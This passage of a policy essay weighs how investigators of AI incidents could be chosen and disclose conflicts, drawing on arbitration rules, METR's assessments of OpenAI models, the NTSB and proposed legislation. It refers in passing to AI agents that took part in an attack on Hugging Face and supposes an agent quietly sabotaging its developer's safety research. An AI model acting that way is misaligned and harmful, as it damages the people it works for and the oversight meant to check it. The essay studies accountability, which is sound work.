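METR's public record shows what an arbitral disclosure would contain. For an investigation agreed on 29 July 2026, the IBA's three-year look-back period begins on 29 July 2023. For that period, METR lists nine assessments of OpenAI's models or methods that involved the company, and a May 2026 report on several developers, including OpenAI. The IBA requires disclosure after only two repeat appointments, but it counts appointments as an arbitrator, and none of METR's ten pieces of work was an arbitration. The number METR would have to disclose therefore depends on what kinds of work an adapted rule would count instead of appointments.

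| What counts | METR as an organisation | Each investigator personally |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reviews only | None, or one if the May 2026 report counts because it covered 44 incidents | Not shown in METR's list |
| Incident reviews, model tests and other assessments | Ten | Not shown in METR's list |

On the narrowest reading, METR would have had nothing to disclose, although it had just tested one of the models that took part in the attack. Other IBA entries fit better. Chambers' *From Disclosure to Social Media* explains that the 2024 revision added one for arbitrators who have acted even once in the past three years as an expert for a party in an unrelated matter. Testing a model is much more like expert work than like judging a dispute. Another entry covers arbitrators whose employer is currently providing services to a party without their involvement, which is close to what METR's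 other researcher was doing at OpenAI in late July.

The new definition should depend on whether the developer gave the reviewer money, free use of its models or access that the public lacks, rather than on a signed contract. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements it wanted. This definition would include those pilots but exclude METR's tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which METR did without the company's involvement.

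The disclosure also has to cover both organisations and people. The IBA guidelines in principle treat arbitrators as sharing their employer's identity, so METR's record would count for Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra even if they had worked on none of the earlier assessments. Ryan Greenblatt joined the investigation from Redwood, and METR now lists him as staff. If only METR's record counted, the disclosure would omit any work he had done for OpenAI while at Redwood.

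The following is a hypothetical draft of such a disclosure, based on published records. METR did not issue it.

> **Ties to OpenAI on 29 July 2026**
>
> 1. Since July 2023, METR has published nine assessments that involved OpenAI. They covered GPT-4o (August 2024), o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (January 2025), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), the methods for testing gpt-oss (October 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). OpenAI also took part in METR's May 2026 report on several developers.
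> 2. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, published an assessment of GPT-4 in March 2023, before the three-year period began.
> 3. Since 21 July, one METR employee and one Redwood employee have been testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI may redact their published summary.
> 4. METR takes no payment for its assessments. OpenAI is providing free use of its models for this investigation.
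> 5. Redwood's earlier work with OpenAI: (Redwood to complete).
> 6. Past jobs at OpenAI, shares in it, close friendships with its managers and public statements about the attack: (each investigator to complete).
> 7. Talks with OpenAI about further work: (METR, Redwood and each investigator to complete).
>
> **Update, 26 August 2026:** About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free credits.

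METR could have written most of the first four items quickly. The last three matter more because outsiders would struggle to find the answers. The draft includes the GPT-4 assessment because it falls within UNCITRAL's five-year period, though it falls outside the IBA's three-year period.

The letter would be more useful if it gave a total. METR lists sixteen assessments with company involvement over the same three years. Ten involved OpenAI and eight involved Anthropic, including two that involved both. OpenAI's share is far higher than the 18% of Anthony Bingham's appointments that involved Knowles, but the comparison is unfair to METR because it earned no fees from this work, and few companies build the most advanced models, so any busy evaluator will deal with the same ones repeatedly.

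A neutral decision-maker would probably have let METR's staff investigate. The record shows frequent contact with OpenAI and a wish for more, but no income from the company. The decision-maker might reasonably have asked METR to let others make any judgement of its June test, and to disclose in the report that a colleague of the investigators was testing OpenAI's monitoring at the same time.

### Which rules transfer

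The table sorts the main arbitral rules by how well they would suit incident reviews. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and no official body has endorsed it.

| Arbitral rule | Verdict | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make reasonable enquiries about their own ties | Transfers unchanged | Only they can search their own records |
| If in doubt, disclose | Transfers unchanged | It costs little, and readers cannot ask |
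| A disclosure is not an admission of bias | Transfers unchanged | Otherwise reviewers would have reason to hide ties |
| Reviewers report new ties as they arise | Transfers unchanged | Developers may offer new work during a review |
| Disclosure of repeat appointments within three years | Needs adapting | Count all work with money, credits or special access, by organisation and by person |
| Disclosure to the parties | Needs adapting | Publish it, and send confidential details to whoever rules on objections |
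| Thirty days to object | Needs adapting | Allow days, not weeks, and let the work continue |
| Removal after a successful challenge | Needs adapting | Allow reviewers to step back from particular questions |
| The duty to disclose ends with the decision | Needs adapting | Continue it for two years to show later work |
| Only a party may object | Fails | The developer would be the only party |
| Silence counts as acceptance | Fails for the public | Readers have not agreed to anything |
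| Trade custom can excuse silence about repeat appointments | Fails | Outsiders do not know the custom |
| The case stops during a challenge, as at ICSID | Fails | Evidence may disappear |
| A court can set aside the result | Fails | An incident report has no legal force to remove |

The duty to report new ties would be especially useful where a developer and an evaluator have a long-term agreement, which might allow the evaluator to take on other work for the developer at any time. The IBA does not let arbitrators use a general declaration about future work to avoid reporting new ties, and incident reviewers should not be able to either.

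Silence could still count as acceptance for a regulator or a harmed organisation that had received the disclosure and had a fair chance to respond. If Hugging Face had read the letter in July and did not object, it would have had little cause to complain about those ties in September. A customer who first learned of the ties from a newspaper would not have waived any objection to them.

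## Should someone other than the developer choose the panel?

Hugging Face would have learned about METR's earlier work with OpenAI from a full disclosure letter, but OpenAI would still have picked the investigators. If a developer hires only people who already share its view of a risk, those people may have no ties to disclose. Some arbitration lawyers have long argued that disclosure cannot make up for one side choosing the panel, and that someone else should choose it.

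### Paulsson against Brower and Rosenberg

Jan Paulsson published the argument in 2009 and developed it in his 2010 Miami lecture, where he called party appointment a "moral hazard". In the 2009 article, he reasons that arbitration is legitimate because both sides trust the arbitrator, and that nobody has much reason to trust a stranger picked by an opponent. Parties choose arbitrators to win. He cites two studies of ICC cases in which the losing side's nominee wrote more than 95% of the dissents.

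Defenders of party appointment say three arbitrators catch mistakes that one would miss, and the parties know which specialists they need. Paulsson answers that an institution can appoint three specialists too. He also doubts that a split tribunal reassures the loser. If the grain tribunal rules for the merchant by two votes to one, the shipowner will probably think its own appointee was right and the surveyor misled the chair. It might accept defeat more easily from a single arbitrator whom both sides had an equal say in choosing.

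Paulsson therefore wants the parties to choose every arbitrator jointly, or a neutral body to do it for them. If parties insist on naming their own, he would limit them to a vetted list or keep arbitrators from knowing who appointed them. CPR, an American dispute-resolution institute, wrote a procedure for hiding the appointer into its rules, though according to International Arbitration there was no known reported case of its use. This procedure could not work on a panel chosen only by the developer, because everyone would know who had appointed the members.

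Brower and his co-author Charles Rosenberg reply that parties have named arbitrators for centuries, for instance under the Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States in 1794. They think a party gains little by naming a partisan, because a partisan will lose influence over the other two members. They also expect lists to bring politics into appointments, since candidates would need connections with governments or the institution to be listed. Their main argument is that people accept a tribunal more readily, even when they lose, if they helped create it.

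They also point out that only 12% of investment decisions in 2010 had a dissent, compared with 62% at the US Supreme Court. This does not answer Paulsson, whose complaint is about who dissents, not how often. Their argument about acceptance is better, but neither side offers evidence of how losing parties react.

Most users of arbitration have sided with Brower and Rosenberg. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments* found party appointment still standard practice seven years after the lecture. Scholars remain divided. Smit (2010), in *The pernicious institution of the party-appointed arbitrator*, wanted a neutral institution to appoint all arbitrators in investment disputes, while Giorgetti, in *Who Decides Who Decides in International Investment Arbitration?*, argues against abandoning party appointment.

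Both arguments count against a panel that only the developer chooses. Paulsson wants an arbitrator whom both sides trust, and Brower and Rosenberg find a tribunal acceptable because both sides helped form it. Hugging Face had no part in choosing the team that investigated the attack on it. According to CPR's *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?*, Paulsson has since said he would let informed adults each name a best friend as arbitrator "as long as everything is out in the open". But that concession depends on consent, and the people affected by an AI incident have not given it.

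### An appointing body with ties of its own

Paulsson ended his 2009 article by admitting that his remedies would achieve little unless people could trust the appointing institutions. In July of that year, one of the largest such institutions in the United States stopped its consumer work.

The National Arbitration Forum, a private company in Minnesota, handled more disputes over credit card and other consumer debts than any other American arbitration provider. Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it on 14 July 2009. The Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009) reports that she accused it of consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising for presenting itself as independent. According to the ABA Journal's *An AG's Quick Victory*, she alleged that it was tied to Axiant, a large debt-collection agency, through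 a hedge fund that was one of its owners.

Within a week the Forum agreed to stop taking consumer cases. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) notes that the Forum denied the allegations and kept other work, such as disputes over internet domain names. Because the case settled quickly, no court tested Swanson's claims.

If those claims were true, a cardholder could have checked an arbitrator's own ties and found nothing, because the conflict lay in the ownership of the company that ran the case. A body that assigned reviewers to AI incidents would therefore have to disclose its own owners, donors and income from each developer. It would also need protection from losing business over its reviewers' findings. A bank that disliked the Forum's decisions could name a different company in its next contract, and a developer free to switch between appointing bodies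 could do the same.

### The closed list in sport

Paulsson's example of a good list was the one kept by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the tribunal that later banned Sun Yang. Each side had to pick its arbitrator from this list, which had 267 general members in 2008. He thought this kept out unknown partisans, but warned that an institution could skew such a list towards insiders.

The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein took that concern to court. The International Skating Union had banned her for two years in 2009 because of abnormal blood values, and CAS upheld the ban. After losing in the Swiss courts, she sued the union in Munich for damages.

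The first Munich court refused to enforce Pechstein's agreement to use the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Two of its concerns, according to LawInSport's *A guide to the Higher Regional Court's decision in the Pechstein case*, were that Pechstein had to sign the agreement to compete and that CAS chose only a fifth of the arbitrators on its closed list with athletes' interests in mind. According to Martens and Engelhard's *Is the Pechstein Saga Coming to an End?* (2017), German judges also noted that representatives of Olympic committees and sports federations dominated the council that drew up the list.

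Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Pechstein Saga Continues* follows the case from there. The first court found the arbitration agreement invalid but still rejected her claim for damages. The appeal court in Munich also found the agreement invalid, but the Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2016. Keidel (2016), the union's lawyer, explains in *German Federal Tribunal rejects Claudia Pechstein's claim for damages* that the judges did not think the union had abused its market power by requiring her to sign.

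In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected Claudia Pechstein's complaint about the independence of the Court of Arbitration for Sport by five votes to two, but held that she should have had a public hearing. Germany's Constitutional Court set aside the 2016 judgment in 2022 because she had no right to such a hearing. The Munich judges' criticism of the list therefore never became settled law. The wider question of athletes' access to ordinary courts remains unresolved, and the Federal Court of Justice will hear a doping case about it on 10 February 2027, according to *Sport-Schiedsvereinbarung* (Schebitz, 2026).

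In its defence, CAS pointed out that Pechstein had not challenged any of her arbitrators at the time. That is a fair point about those individuals, but if one had been removed, the replacement would have come from the same list. A roster of AI investigators would have the same problem if only developers and evaluators decided who was on it. Organisations harmed by AI systems would need a say too.

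### The access any panel would need

A neutrally chosen team still cannot explain an incident without the evidence. METR's proposal of 28 July 2026 is the most detailed published account of what investigators would need. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would be able to:

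- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. METR's summary of the proposal lists the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings, but not who should choose the investigators.

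*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that describe how much an outsider could verify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, though the technology for that does not yet exist. The researchers at OpenAI had to take the company's word that its transcripts were unredacted, and a panel drawn by lot would have had to do the same under the same terms.

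### A public investigation agency

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport. Airlines and manufacturers have no say in choosing its investigators. The board can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings, but leaves rule-making to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. This separation lets it criticise a regulator without having to judge rules it wrote itself.

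The NTSB admits companies, including manufacturers, as "parties" to an investigation if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. Boeing's engineers, for example, may examine wreckage alongside government investigators. Parties work under the board's direction and may propose findings, but they do not help write its analysis. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages cannot participate.

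The board can also discipline a party. In June 2024 it found that Boeing had given journalists non-public details about a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the board was gathering. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided which non-public information the investigators could publish.

An AI board could have OpenAI's engineers explain logs and run models while its own staff wrote the report. It could also admit Hugging Face, whose engineers could correct OpenAI's account. The investigators would still depend on people who know the system better than they do and whose employer may face lawsuits.

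After the Hugging Face attack, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported experts' calls for a new federal investigative agency. Senator Edward Markey then introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would have a voluntary system for reporting near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* adds that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as they do for the NTSB.

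Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so it might well have investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It probably could not investigate an agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research without breaking into any computer system.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency more power. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could inspect the AI system and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Lessons from incidents would become rules sooner, but the agency might later have to investigate why a safeguard it had ordered failed. The proposal also covers only models already released to the public, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype.

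An agency can investigate only the incidents it hears about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that, according to Californian officials, the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The paper recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the serious ones and specifying which data developers must keep.

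The main drawbacks would be slower reviews and a shortage of experts. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and a developer may replace the AI model several times in that period. Staff would be hard to find. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which also owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. An agency could hire METR's researchers as contractors, but would then need disclosure rules for them.

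A public board can have political ties too. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended. A president who wanted American developers to move quickly could put similar pressure on an AI board.

### A roster, by lot or by strike list

A neutral body could vet investigators in advance, have them sign confidentiality agreements and put them on a roster. After an incident, it would exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest and draw a team at random. This would stop the developer from picking sympathetic reviewers, and it would weaken their incentive to please the developer, because a lenient report would not lead to another appointment.

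Suppose the roster has twelve people, four of whom tend to be lenient towards developers. A developer that knows who they are and can choose freely will get a lenient panel every time. If the body draws three names at random, the chance of a lenient majority is about 24%.

A strike list can undo most of this benefit if only the developer may strike. If the body draws six names and the developer removes three, the developer gets a lenient majority whenever at least two of the six are lenient, which happens about 73% of the time. If the body draws seven names and lets the developer and the hacked company remove two each, the chance falls to about 7%. The 7% figure assumes that both sides know who is lenient, but the securities cases suggest that a company facing its first incident would use its strikes less well than a developer that deals with these reviewers every year.

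*Don't rage against the machine*, an essay on arbitration, argues that parties and institutions both have interests of their own when they appoint arbitrators, and suggests that AI could make the selection instead. For an AI incident, someone would first have to choose the model, which might come from the developer under review or from a competitor. A public lottery would be easier to check than a selection made by AI.

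The small number of experts is a more serious difficulty. Three experts picked at random might include nobody who understands how training shapes a model's behaviour. The body could draw one person from each of several specialist groups, but after excluding people with conflicts, it might have only one or two names left in a group. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with specialist endorsements, which would help build a roster of specialists over time.

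Developers could agree to use a roster without any new law, and vetting reviewers in advance could save days of negotiation after an incident. But developers could refuse to renew the agreement after a harsh report, so the body running the roster would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. A statute could remove that threat and require developers to give the chosen team access.

### Who pays

Under pooled funding, which Anthropic says it wants in the long run, a reviewer's fee does not depend on the company under review. A central fund could pay every incident team a fixed rate and cover its computing costs, so investigators would not need free credits from the developer.

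Even if a fund paid the reviewers, the developer could still pick lenient ones, and reviewers would still depend on the developer for future access. The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were chosen as well as how they were paid, by assigning them at random.

The source of the money also matters. If three developers voluntarily supplied most of it, each could threaten to withdraw its funding. Philanthropic donors may have links to AI companies' shares. A compulsory levy would be steadier, but it would need legislation, as would most public spending on a new fund. A voluntary pool would need only a contract. Neither a levy nor a voluntary pool should delay an investigation if the money is in place before an incident.

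### Developer choice with outside approval

Developers could also still propose the panel but let someone else accept or reject it, much as the US Justice Department approves corporate monitors. This would be the easiest change to make soon. The developer would nominate people it trusted with its secrets, so access should be easier to arrange, and an approver who already had the nominees' disclosure letters could decide within days.

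As with monitors, approval does little to stop a developer from proposing only like-minded teams. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. For incident reviews, those terms could require the developer to tell the approver about every team it approached, including any that refused its conditions.

It is less clear who should approve the panel. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They designed it to oversee auditors, not to select them, but it could also approve incident teams. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which such a body would oversee,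 so people outside the evaluation field should help write its rules.

A developer could voluntarily seek approval for its review team, but only a law could stop it from publishing a report by a team the approver had rejected. The approver could at least warn readers by announcing the rejection.

| Option | What it fixes | Speed | Expertise and access | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The developer's choice of investigators and control over evidence | Early facts in weeks, but a full report may take a year or more | Subpoena power; hard to recruit specialists without help from developers | Needed |
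| Roster with a lottery | Selection of sympathetic reviewers; hope of another appointment | Fast if vetting happens in advance | Few specialists; access depends on an agreement or a law | Not needed for a voluntary scheme |
| Roster with a strike list | Extreme choices, if both sides can strike and know the reviewers | A few days longer than a lottery | As for a lottery, with fewer names left after strikes | Not needed for a voluntary scheme |
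| Pooled or government funding | Dependence on the developer's fees | Little delay if money is already available | Can pay for outside computing; does not secure access | Needed for a levy and most public money |
| Developer choice with outside approval | Obvious conflicts of interest | Days, if the approver is ready | Keeps people the developer trusts; the approver needs technical knowledge | Not needed unless approval is compulsory |
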